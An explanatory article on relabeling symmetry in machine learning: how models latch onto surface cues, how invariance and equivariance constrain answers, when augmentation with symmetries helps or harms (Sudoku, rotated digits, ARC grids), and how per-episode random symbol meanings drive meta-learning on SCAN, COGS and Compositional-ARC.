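# Training with Randomized Labels and Symmetries to Make Models Learn Structure

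## What relabeling symmetry is and why models rely on surface cues

Many problems do not depend on the names in them. A Sudoku puzzle is equally hard if every 3 becomes a 7 and every 7 a 3, and a computer program runs as before if a programmer renames its variables consistently. Relabeling means replacing the symbols, colors or labels in a problem with others through a one-to-one mapping. A task has relabeling symmetry when this replacement leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in the matching way. Neural networks often fail to learn this symmetry. They learn by adjusting numerical weights until their outputs fit a set of examples, and they can do this by memorizing facts about particular names, then fail when the names change. Researchers try to prevent this by shuffling names in the training data, adding copies of examples with other harmless changes, or designing networks whose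 answers cannot depend on names.

The same/different task is a minimal example of the problem. In the version from *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024), the training data consist of four strings: AA and BB, labeled "same", and AB and BA, labeled "different". The test strings are CC and CD, whose letters never occur in training. A four-entry lookup table gets every training string right, and so does checking whether the two symbols are equal.

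| String | Lookup table | "Are the two symbols equal?" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | same | same | same |
| BB | same | same | same |
| AB | different | different | different |
| BA | different | different | different |
| CC | no entry | same | same |
| CD | no entry | different | different |

The table must use a default answer for CC and CD, and any fixed default is right for one and wrong for the other. Both procedures are perfectly accurate on the training strings, so training accuracy doesn't show which one a model has learned.

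### The symmetry in mathematical terms

Suppose a permutation g of the symbols A, B and C sends A to B, B to C and C to A. Applying g twice sends A to C, B to A and C to B, and applying it a third time returns every symbol to itself. Three symbols have six permutations. Written as the images of A, B and C in order, they are ABC (which changes nothing), ACB, BAC, BCA (which is g), CAB and CBA. Performing any two in succession has the same effect as performing one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call a set of transformations with these two properties a group. The permutations of the nine Sudoku digits form a group with 362,880 members.

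A group action specifies what each transformation does to a whole example. Here it works letter by letter, so g turns AB into BC and AA into BB. The orbit of an example contains every version of it that the group's transformations produce. The orbit of AA is {AA, BB, CC}, and the orbit of AB is {AB, AC, BA, BC, CA, CB}. The nine possible two-letter strings fall into these two orbits, one for each answer.

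A function f is invariant if applying any transformation g in the group to any input x leaves the output unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). The equality rule is invariant, since it gives "different" for AB, BC and every other string in that orbit. There are 512 ways to assign "same" or "different" to the nine strings, and 32 of them agree with the four training strings. Only one of those 32 is invariant, because an invariant function gives all strings in an orbit one label, and the training strings fix the label for both orbits.

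Equivariance is the corresponding idea for tasks whose answer is a symbol. It requires f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that when the input is transformed, the output is transformed in the matching way. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with associative recall, where a model must return the symbol that followed the query earlier in the sequence. Under the permutation g above, "AB … A" with answer B becomes "BC … B" with answer C, so a model that still answered B would be invariant but wrong. Some tasks also rely on fixed relations between particular symbols, and for these the paper allows only permutations that preserve those relations.

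### Surface cues, shortcuts and structural solutions

Suppose the training data for the same/different task also included AC and CB, both labeled "different". The letter C would then occur only in "different" strings. Its presence would be a surface cue, a feature of how a problem is presented that the task's rule does not depend on. A model that answers "different" whenever a string contains C has learned a shortcut, a method that gets training examples right but fails when conditions change, in this case on CC. A structural solution uses only the relations that the rule depends on, in this case whether the two symbols are equal.

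The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore separate the classes by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and class.

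People expect a model to use shape in those pictures, but nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between an input feature and the answer as spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task, however strong the correlation is. In photographs of land birds and water birds, the background is spurious if the goal is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but it becomes relevant, and the plumage spurious, if the goal is to classify by habitat. Whether names are relevant also depends on the task, so someone who wants a model to ignore them has to indicate somehow that they are irrelevant.

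### Why training need not find the rule

The worry predates the term. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the neural networks then popular in cognitive science could not learn rules over variables, such as "return X, whatever X is". In one simulation, he trained a network with ten input units and ten output units to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. Given ten ones, the network returned nine ones and a zero. In another, a word-prediction network trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Marcus conceded that the copying network's answer was a reasonable induction, since the last output digit had never been 1 in training, but people generalize differently.

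He attributes this to how the weights change. In these networks, every word or digit position has its own input unit and output unit. The training algorithm changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it starts from, so the weights from a unit that is never active in training keep their initial values. The algorithm also adjusts the weights into each output unit independently of the other output units. More examples of the same kind therefore do not help, and a network trained on "an X is an X" with 999 words is no better prepared for the thousandth.

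Marcus's criticism holds for some networks and not for others. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved a version of it for fully connected networks in which each symbol has its own input units, and also proved that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can escape it with enough varied data. Even a fully connected network can succeed if the symbols come in a different form. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represent each symbol as a random list of numbers spread over many shared input units, so that a new symbol passes through weights that training has already shaped. They first write down by hand a network with four hidden units that solves the same/different task. With u and v standing for the sums of the numbers in the first and second symbol, it computes

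f = |u + v| − ρ|u − v|

and answers "same" when f is positive. For two equal symbols the second term vanishes. For two different symbols f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94 percent at ρ = 10 and approaches certainty as ρ grows.

The network is thus easily capable of a structural solution, but training may not produce anything like one. Tong and Pehlevan found that the outcome depends on how much the network's internal representations change during training. They estimate that about five training symbols are enough when the representations change a great deal. When the representations barely change, the number of symbols needed can grow with the square of the list length.

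Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. A shortcut that answers all of them correctly reduces the error as well as the intended rule does, so which one the network learns depends on which is easier to reach. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture, the training data, the error measure and the optimization method. Cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, does little to make a network keep learning once a simple predictor works. But the architecture can rule out some shortcuts. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used the location shortcut in the star-and-moon task.

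Researchers distinguish two ways that models that read sequences can arrive at an answer. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested for each separately. They used sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a character to classify. To test in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the queried character out of the context.

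If labels stay fixed throughout training and the queried character also appears in the context, both strategies give the right answer. The stored association tends to win early, at least in a simplified setting that Musat and colleagues analyzed mathematically, a two-layer transformer trained on associative recall. Once the association is in place, the examples it covers produce almost no error, and so almost no pressure to develop the circuit that looks up the answer in the context. When memorization is strong and the vocabulary large, the gradient that reaches this circuit shrinks by the factor

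r + (1 − r)v

where r is the share of queries with symbols too rare to memorize, and v is the share of the remaining queries whose answer departs from the usual association. If both are 10 percent, the factor is 0.19, and the lookup circuit receives less than a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. Shuffling the associations in every sequence pushes v toward 1, and the factor goes to 1 with it.

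Frequency matters for a related reason. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that a learner relies on context for rare items because it sees too few of them to memorize their labels reliably. Repetition gradually makes memory more accurate than context. A model may also abandon the strategy it learned first. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on characters with fixed labels and tested them on sequences in which two characters had swapped labels. For a while the models followed the swapped labels. With further training, they instead chose the character's original label from those shown in the context. The models fit their training data well throughout, so only the swap revealed the change.

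### What shuffling the names can achieve

One remedy is to give every training example a new random relabeling, so that no fixed association with a name predicts the answer. A uniformly random permutation sends a given symbol to each symbol in the alphabet with equal probability. Whatever the original string was, its first letter is now equally likely to be any letter, so learning that it is an A does not change the odds of "same" and "different".

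A model that stops using names has not necessarily found the intended rule, though people often conflate the two claims. The argument for the first claim also covers only single names, not whole strings. With only three letters in training, a table of nine entries solves the same/different task perfectly and is invariant under every permutation of those letters, but it has no entry for a pair containing a new letter, such as CD. This is why researchers test with symbols that never appear in training, and why the number of training symbols matters.

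The second claim can fail even when the first is fully true. For example, the intended rule for three-letter strings might be "are the first two symbols equal?", with training data that contains AAB (yes), ABB (no), and every relabeling of both. The rule "are the last two symbols different?" also fits all of these examples. Both rules are exactly invariant under relabeling because neither refers to a particular symbol, but they disagree on AAA and ABC. More relabeling cannot separate them, because they give the same answer on every relabeled copy of AAB or ABB. Separating them requires an example from another orbit, such as AAA.

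Real data contain many more such alternatives, and in experiments models have used them after relabeling. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case in which developers removed names instead of shuffling them. Amazon's hiring tool favored men, and deleting applicants' names from their résumés did not remove the bias, because the model could still infer gender from other entries, such as the name of a women's college.

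## Choosing relabelings that leave the right answer unchanged

Shuffling names is harmless only if the shuffled example still comes with the right answer. Exchanging 3 and 7 does no harm in Sudoku, but it turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + 7 = 5, and a model trained on such sums would learn false arithmetic. Before transforming any training data, one has to find out which transformations the task permits. This takes four steps:

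1. List the candidate transformations, such as permuting the digits, swapping two rows or turning a picture upside down.
2. State what must happen to the answer under each one, and so whether the task calls for invariance or equivariance.
3. Compare this statement with the task's rule. If the rule is too complicated for a proof, run a trusted solver on many examples and on their transformed versions, and compare the answers.
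4. Discard every transformation that produces a mismatch.

A single mismatch rules out a transformation, but matches on any number of examples don't prove that it will work on the next one. Not every transformation needs a separate check, because some are combinations of others. If f(gx) = g f(x) and f(hx) = h f(x) for every input x, then f(ghx) = g f(hx) = gh f(x), so applying h and then g also works. Any permutation of nine digits can be made by swapping two digits at a time, so checking the 36 possible swaps covers every permutation.

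### The symmetries of Sudoku

In a completed Sudoku grid, every row, column and 3×3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The input is a partly filled grid and the answer is the completed grid, so the requirement is equivariance, meaning that transforming the puzzle must transform its solution in the same way. A reversible transformation meets this requirement if both it and its reverse always turn valid completed grids into valid completed grids. The transformed solution is then valid and agrees with the transformed clues. It is also the only solution, because undoing the transformation on a second one would give a second solution to the original puzzle, which has only one.

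| Transformation | Why the grid stays valid | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the nine digits | Nine different digits remain nine different digits | 9! = 362,880 |
| Reorder the three bands | Whole blocks move together | 6 |
| Reorder the three stacks | Whole blocks move together | 6 |
| Reorder the rows within each band | Every block keeps its digits | 6³ = 216 |
| Reorder the columns within each stack | Every block keeps its digits | 6³ = 216 |
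| Transpose the grid, or leave it as it is | Rows and columns trade places, and blocks remain blocks | 2 |

These choices are independent of one another, so the total is

9! × 2 × 6⁸ = 1,218,998,108,160

or about 1.2 trillion transformations. Pereira (2026), in *Counting, Symmetries and Equivalence Classes of Sudoku Grids*, derives this number and cites a proof by Adler and Adler that the list is complete. Rotations and reflections add nothing new. A quarter turn, for example, is a transposition followed by reversing the order of the columns, which amounts to reversing the stacks and the columns within each stack. For nearly every grid, all 1.2 trillion versions are different. The roughly 6.67 × 10²¹ valid grids fall into just 5,472,730,538 orbits.

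Swapping two rows from different bands is not on the list, but a careless test could let it through. Consider this valid grid:

```
1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9
4 5 6 | 7 8 9 | 1 2 3
7 8 9 | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6
------+-------+------
8 9 7 | 2 3 1 | 5 6 4
2 3 1 | 5 6 4 | 8 9 7
5 6 4 | 8 9 7 | 2 3 1
------+-------+------
3 1 2 | 6 4 5 | 9 7 8
6 4 5 | 9 7 8 | 3 1 2
9 7 8 | 3 1 2 | 6 4 5
```

Swapping the third and fourth rows produces another valid grid, because in each stack the two rows happen to contain the same three digits. In most grids they don't, and the swap puts repeated digits into a block. Even in this grid, swapping the first and fourth rows leaves two 7s, two 8s and two 9s in the top left block. A proof from the rule prevents the mistake of assuming that a swap which works on one grid works on all of them, but checking with a solver prevents it only if the test examples are varied enough.

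A small change to the rules can also remove most of the symmetries. In killer sudoku, the clues are the totals of groups of cells. Two cells that total 3 must contain 1 and 2, but swapping the digits 1 and 9 turns them into 9 and 2, which total 11. Only two of the 362,880 digit permutations let us calculate each new total from the old one. These are the permutation that changes nothing and the one that replaces each digit d with 10 − d, which changes the total of a group of n cells from s to 10n − s.

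### What a wrong symmetry costs

Suppose the task is to say whether a two-letter string contains an A, and the nine strings made from A, B and C are equally common. A classifier that is invariant under all permutations of the letters must give the same answer for every string in the orbit {AA, BB, CC}. The best choice is "no", which is wrong for AA. In the other orbit, four strings contain an A and two do not, so the best choice is "yes", which is wrong for BC and CB. The classifier therefore gets at least three of the nine strings wrong, regardless of its size or how long it trains. If the classifier only has to be invariant under swapping B and C, all the strings in each orbit have the same right answer, so it can get all nine right.

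The same reasoning gives a general lower bound. An invariant classifier does best by choosing the most common label in each orbit, so it errs on all examples with any other label:

error ≥ sum over all orbits of the probability of the examples that carry a minority label

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for finite groups. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to data in which some members of an orbit are more common than others, and shows that a sufficiently flexible invariant classifier can reach the bound.

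Digit recognition is the standard example. If a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is exactly a 9, each 6 shares an orbit with a 9. With ten equally common digits, 6s and 9s make up 20 percent of the data, and an invariant classifier mislabels at least half of them, so its error is at least 10 percent. If 6s made up 15 percent of the data and 9s only 5 percent, the classifier could label them all 6, and the bound would fall to 5 percent.

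In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues compared this bound with the accuracy of two real networks on printed digits. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square.

| Accuracy on printed digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network | Limit if a turned 6 is exactly a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | 96.6% | 92.5% | 90% |
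| Only 6s | 94.9% | 63.1% | 50% |
| Only 9s | 96.1% | 76.2% | 50% |

The invariant network did slightly better than the limit, probably because a turned 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. The difference is easier to detect in handwritten digits, where the invariant network reached 96.2 percent and the ordinary one 98.2 percent. The invariant network had more trouble with 2s, scoring 91.8 percent instead of 98.6, because a reflected 2 can look like a 5. This collision is easier to overlook than the one between 6 and 9, which is a good reason to check every transformation in a group, or at least enough of them to generate the rest.

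Augmentation with a wrong symmetry runs into the same difficulty. If the training set contains every digit both upright and upside down with its original label, the same picture appears sometimes as a 6 and sometimes as a 9, and no network can fit both. In their 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues showed networks two pictures of three toy ducks, with the ducks in the second picture rotated by a multiple of 45 degrees. The task was to name the rotation. In one version, the researchers reversed the direction of the right answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Turning both pictures together can change which duck is on the left, so the answer was no longer invariant. Rotations by 0 and 180 degrees are their own reversals and cause no conflict, but for the other six rotations half of the labels in an orbit contradict the other half. The best possible accuracy is thus

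2/8 × 100% + 6/8 × 50% = 62.5%

The invariant network's results matched this limit. Adding rotated copies to the ordinary network's training data also lowered its accuracy.

A wrong equivariance does similar harm. In a simulated robot task from the 2023 paper, the network had to mirror its action whenever the scene was mirrored. Mirroring the action is right for stacking a triangle on a cube, but wrong for pushing red cubes to the left and yellow triangles to the right, because red cubes belong on the left in the mirrored scene too. If c is the share of stacking tasks, the highest possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates stayed close to this limit.

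### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The bound counts only conflicts between examples that actually occur. Many transformations also produce examples that never occur in the data, such as an upside-down 4. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases for each example x and transformation g:

| Type | Condition | Digit turned by 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | gx occurs in the data, and f(gx) = g f(x) | 0 |
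| Incorrect | gx occurs in the data, but f(gx) ≠ g f(x) | 6 |
| Extrinsic | gx does not occur in the data | 4 |

The same group can be correct for some examples and incorrect or extrinsic for others. Only incorrect equivariance forces even a fully flexible classifier to make errors. Extrinsic equivariance can help or harm, depending on how the transformation changes the features the network would otherwise use.

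In other versions of the duck task, the camera looks at the ducks from an angle, so turning the picture differs from turning the ducks and produces a picture the camera could never take. The invariant network still beat the ordinary one, especially with little training data. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies of the pictures helped it almost as much.

Four points in space, two in each class, can illustrate the harm. One class lies above a horizontal plane and the other below it, so a linear classifier can separate them by height. If the classifier has to be invariant to flipping the sign of the height, it can use only the other two coordinates. In the 2023 paper's example, each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square in those coordinates, and no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. The flipped points never occur in the data,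 so the symmetry contradicts no label, but it removes the only easy way to tell the classes apart. A robot experiment in the same paper had the same problem. Shades of gray distinguished the left side of the workspace from the right, which made the mirrored scenes extrinsic. The mirror-equivariant network succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials and the ordinary network in 99.5 percent.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proposes a test for how much transformed examples differ from the original data. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues apply random transformations to half of the examples and train a classifier to identify the transformed ones. Accuracy near 50 percent means that the two halves look alike. If every object appears in only one orientation, a perfect classifier reaches 1 − 1/(2n) for a group of n transformations, because one of the n transformations changes nothing. The researchers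 applied the test to several standard collections of molecules and 3D shapes and found strongly preferred orientations in all of them.

Augmentation can still be valid when the data has such a preference, but it may destroy useful information. Lawrence and colleagues prove for a simple regression model that augmentation can increase the error even when the true answer is fully invariant. This can happen when a feature that changes under the transformation is strongly correlated with one that determines the answer. They therefore recommend also checking whether the label can be predicted from the orientation alone. Their results on real data were mixed, and equivariant methods still helped on some datasets with strong preferences. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that only look similar when rotated. The results on printed digits partly support both views, since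 the invariant network misclassified many 6s but still did better than guessing.

An extrinsic transformation is less risky for a puzzle with explicit rules than for photographs. Some Sudoku publishers arrange their clues in a symmetrical pattern, and reordering the rows usually destroys that symmetry. The resulting puzzle would never appear in their books, but the rules still determine its solution, so the label is certain to be right.

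### Transforming one example or the whole puzzle

Sometimes nobody knows the rule in advance. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that each contain a few pairs of colored grids. In each puzzle, one hidden rule changes the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a "gravity" puzzle, colored cells fall to the bottom of the grid. If someone rotates only one pair by 90 degrees, cells fall sideways in that pair and down in the rest, so "everything falls down" no longer explains all the examples.

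Which transformations of a single pair are safe depends on the rule:

| Rule | Left-right mirror | Top-bottom mirror | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolor the largest object | safe | safe | safe |
| Recolor all horizontal bars | safe | safe | breaks the rule |
| Keep only the topmost object | safe | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
| Move every object one cell to the right | breaks the rule | safe | breaks the rule |

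Such rules are common enough to have their own categories. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) groups ARC-style puzzles by 16 concepts, including "Above and Below", "Top and Bottom 2D" and "Horizontal and Vertical".

Turning every grid in a puzzle the same way, including the test grid and its answer, is a different operation, and it works for any rule. If the original rule r gives y = r(x), then after a turn g the grids satisfy gy = (g r g⁻¹)(gx). The new rule, g r g⁻¹, turns the grid back, applies the old rule, and turns the result again. The puzzle therefore remains consistent, but with a new rule, such as "everything falls to the right". Someone can turn the puzzle this way without knowing the original rule.

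Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, justify a network that treats all orientations and colors alike by default on the grounds that a whole puzzle is just as likely to appear in one orientation as in another. A particular puzzle may still have a preferred direction, which the network gets from a random input whose distribution is adjusted for each puzzle during training. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, give their network a task embedding, a list of learned numbers that identifies the puzzle. Each flipped, rotated or recolored copy of a puzzle counts as a new task and gets its own embedding. Shifted and enlarged copies keep the original embedding, on the assumption that position and scale do not affect the rule.

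Without such an indication of the task, even a consistent transformation can fail. *Infusing Lattice Symmetry Priors in Attention Mechanisms for Sample-Efficient Abstract Geometric Reasoning* (2023) describes training a separate model for each ARC puzzle on recolored copies, applying the same color mapping to all examples in a copy. If the rule were "paint red objects blue", one copy might require painting red objects blue and another might require leaving them red, and a model that receives only the input grid could not determine which is correct. This problem does not arise for purely geometric tasks, which the paper explicitly assumes are unaffected by the choice of colors.

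Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, considered using transformed pairs as extra tests for programs written by language models. Land gave up the idea partly because a correct program for a gravity puzzle would fail on a rotated pair. Recolored pairs were of little use because a program that overfits the original pairs usually passes the recolored ones too. A useful test needs new inputs with correct outputs, and producing those outputs requires already knowing the rule.

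### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

A valid transformation keeps the labels right, but that alone doesn't explain why it would stop a model from using a shortcut. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) gives a causal explanation. In photographs, cows usually stand in green pastures and camels in deserts, because the country where the picture is taken influences both the animal and the landscape, so a model can use the landscape to predict the animal. Moving cows into deserts and photographing them there would break this link. Statisticians call this an intervention, because it sets the landscape independently of its usual causes. Randomly changing the colors of existing pictures may have a similar effect with much less work.

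Ilse and colleagues write an example as x = f_X(h_d, h_y). Here h_y stands for features that the label causes, such as the animal's shape, and h_d for features that come from the surroundings, such as the color of the ground. The function f_X is the process that combines them into a picture. An augmentation simulates an intervention if

aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

where do(h_d) means setting h_d from outside, in this case at random. In words, changing the finished example must have the same result as changing the surroundings before the example came into being, while everything that the label causes stays as it was. For a group of transformations, this follows if f_X is equivariant and every g leaves h_y alone:

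g · f_X(h_d, h_y) = f_X(g · h_d, g · h_y) = f_X(g · h_d, h_y)

In the same/different task, h_y is whether the two letters are equal, and h_d is which letters they are. In the earlier case where C occurs only in "different" strings, the choice of letters is correlated with the label, as the landscape is with the animal. Permuting the letters of CA might give BC, which is also what choosing other letters for a "different" string would have produced. The condition fails when the task is to detect an A, because the choice of letters then belongs to h_y. It also fails for 6 and 9, because the orientation of the shape is part of what makes it a 6 and so belongs to h_y.

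One can check the condition by inspection in this small task, but Ilse and colleagues point out that this is usually impossible with real data. An augmentation may miss some of the features in h_d or also change some in h_y. They argue that it can still improve results if it weakens the misleading correlation more than it damages the useful features. To choose among augmentations, they train a classifier to recognize which source a picture came from and select the augmentation that makes this hardest. An augmentation that erased the animal along with the landscape could also do well on this test, so a check on the label is still needed.

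*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion for problems where the input causes the outcome and a hidden factor influences both. If the outcome function satisfies f(gx) = f(x), transforming the inputs is equivalent to intervening on the process that generates them. This reduces the bias from the hidden factor if the transformation changes the misleading features. A valid symmetry may therefore do nothing to remove a particular shortcut. Suppose that in every Sudoku solution in a training set, the center cell has the same digit as the top left cell. Permuting the digits preserves this coincidence in every copy, but randomly reordering the columns within each stack breaks it.

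## Giving symbols new meanings in every training sequence

A language model reads the examples of a task and the question about them as one sequence. The meanings of the symbols can therefore change from one training sequence to the next, as long as each sequence contains enough examples to work out the current meanings. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several solved examples of a task, called demonstrations, and a query, whose answer the model must produce.
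2. Draw a random one-to-one mapping of the symbols.
3. Apply the mapping to the demonstrations, the query and the correct answer alike.
4. Make sure that the demonstrations determine the mapping, at least for the symbols that the answer requires.
5. Draw a new mapping for the next sequence.

Skipping the last step defeats the purpose. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews, and each prompt has four demonstrations and a query:

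| Review | Original label | Fixed relabeling, every prompt | New relabeling, first prompt | New relabeling, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delight | positive | foo | foo | bar |
| Dull | negative | bar | bar | foo |
| Very funny | positive | foo | foo | bar |
| A waste of time | negative | bar | bar | foo |
| Superb (query) | positive | foo | foo | bar |

If "foo" replaces "positive" in every prompt, the model can store that mapping in its weights and answer the query without reading the demonstrations. If each prompt has its own mapping, a model that ignores the demonstrations is right only half the time with two equally common labels, or 1/k of the time with k.

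The best possible prediction averages over all mappings g that might be in use:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(g | demonstrations) × P(answer | query, g)

Under the fixed relabeling, one mapping has probability 1 before the model processes any demonstrations. Under the new relabelings, both mappings start at 1/2, and a single demonstration identifies the right one if the model has already learned that the task is about sentiment. The other three demonstrations help rule out different tasks, such as sorting reviews by length. When k labels are permuted among themselves, the demonstrations must include at least k − 1 of them, since the last follows by elimination. If the labels come from a larger pool, every label has to appear because the last can no longer be found by elimination.

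### From permuted verbs to random grammars

*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) applied this procedure to SCAN, a collection of instructions paired with actions, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. In one SCAN test, "jump" appears only by itself in the training data, while the other verbs appear in thousands of combinations. At test time, the model must carry out instructions such as "jump twice". An ordinary recurrent network got over 99 percent of its training instructions right but only 0.03 percent of the test instructions.

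Lake instead trained a network on small tasks called episodes, each with 20 solved instructions and 20 queries. In every episode, Lake randomly reassigned the four actions to the verbs "jump", "run", "walk" and "look", while words like "twice" kept their meanings. Of the 24 possible assignments, Lake withheld the correct one and trained on the other 23. The network stored the solved instructions in a separate memory and consulted it to answer the queries. For the final test, Lake kept the weights fixed and loaded only the four verbs with their true meanings into the memory. The network got 99.95 percent right. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns how to learn a new task from its examples.

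A second experiment came close to directly comparing fixed and changing meanings. Lake added 20 verbs and 20 actions. An ordinary network that saw every verb with one fixed meaning reached 12.26 percent accuracy, although 23 of the 24 verbs now occurred in all kinds of combinations. The network with changing meanings reached 98.71 percent, even though "jump" never meant JUMP in its training. Adding vocabulary was therefore not enough on its own. The comparison wasn't fully direct because the ordinary network had no separate memory and had never seen "jump" in a combination, while the other network had often seen it in combinations with meanings other than JUMP.

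Changing the meanings did not always make the network use its memory. Lake also trained it to reproduce the answers to the solved instructions, and without this extra task the four-verb version scored only 5.43 percent. It learned the words with stable meanings but failed on the verbs. With 24 verbs, the network did not need the extra task, probably because it could no longer reduce its error much without the memory. Even the full method, trained on answers of up to 22 actions, got only 16.64 percent of those with 24 to 28 actions right. It also could not handle symbols that never appeared in training.

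Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, extended the approach to the rules themselves and called the result meta-learning for compositionality. In their main task, made-up words stand for colored circles or operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Every episode has a random grammar with four color words and three operation words. Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 such grammars. They gave 25 people and the network the same test, with 14 solved examples and 10 queries from a new grammar.

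| | People | Network, answers sampled at random from its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer is longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translate word for word, as if every word were a color | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's accuracy is similar to people's partly by design. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer to about 20 percent of the training queries with one containing typical human mistakes, and they chose that share to match people's accuracy. When the network always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 solved examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

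Lake and Baroni also tested the method on SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. They kept the original grammar and permuted the words in 95 percent of the episodes, leaving the rest unpermuted because perfect symmetry between the words can slow training. The error rate was at most 0.22 percent on three SCAN tests of new word combinations. On COGS sentences that use words in new ways, it was 0.87 percent, compared with 6.08 percent for an ordinary transformer. But the network got every answer wrong on longer SCAN instructions and on COGS sentences with new structures. Permuting words doesn't change a sentence's length or structure, so it gave the network no practice with longer instructions or new structures.

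### How much the names still matter

If training had made the network fully equivariant, its accuracy on a query would not depend on which words and colors appear in it. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), using a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without the human mistakes. They wrote 100 random queries for the grammar from the human experiment and tried each with every assignment of words to meanings. The network answered 51 queries correctly under all assignments and 25 under none. For the remaining 24, whether the answer was right depended on the assignment, which violates equivariance.

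Goodale and Mascarenhas closely examined one query with 4,320 assignments, of which the network got 46 percent right. Accuracy depended heavily on which color appeared only by itself in the solved examples. It was 62 percent when that color was green and 16 percent when it was yellow, although the training grammars had paired words and colors at random. Shuffling the order of the solved examples raised overall accuracy to 64 percent, but accuracy for yellow was still only 41 percent. Some errors follow from a different way of grouping the words in the query, but counting those answers as correct raises overall accuracy only to 70 percent with the original order and 86 percent with shuffling.

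The network also had difficulty with unfamiliar rules. Its training grammars contained operations that produce two to eight circles, and it could learn "repeat n times" for those numbers but not for one or nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without operations that produce four circles, and it could not reliably repeat a circle four times. People would presumably learn the missing number without effort, though nobody has tested this.

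Changing the names can also make a test look harder than it is. Lake and Baroni monitored training with 200 grammars that did not occur in the training set. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of them had the same combination of operations as a training grammar, with different names. The network could score well on those 179 by recognizing a familiar combination and reading off the new names. It still did poorly on some of the 200, getting only 41, 52 and 54 percent of the answers right on the worst three. Lake and Baroni were stricter about the grammar in the human experiment and excluded every relabeled version of it from training.

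### Changing rules in spatial puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to colored grids like those in ARC. In each episode, a shape, a color and a neighboring object each signal a transformation. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and objects next to a gray diagonal might grow upward. Twelve solved examples show each signal alone and in pairs. The query combines all three, so the object must move, flip and grow. The next episode assigns different transformations to the signals.

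Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on 82,908 episodes, then tested it on sets of three transformations that it had never had to combine. For comparison, they ran an easier version in which three solved examples showed the full combination.

| Model | Full combination shown | Only single signals and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on these puzzles | 99.92% | 78.26% |
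| 8-billion-parameter model trained on ARC puzzles | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same model with test-time training | not tested | 78.20% |
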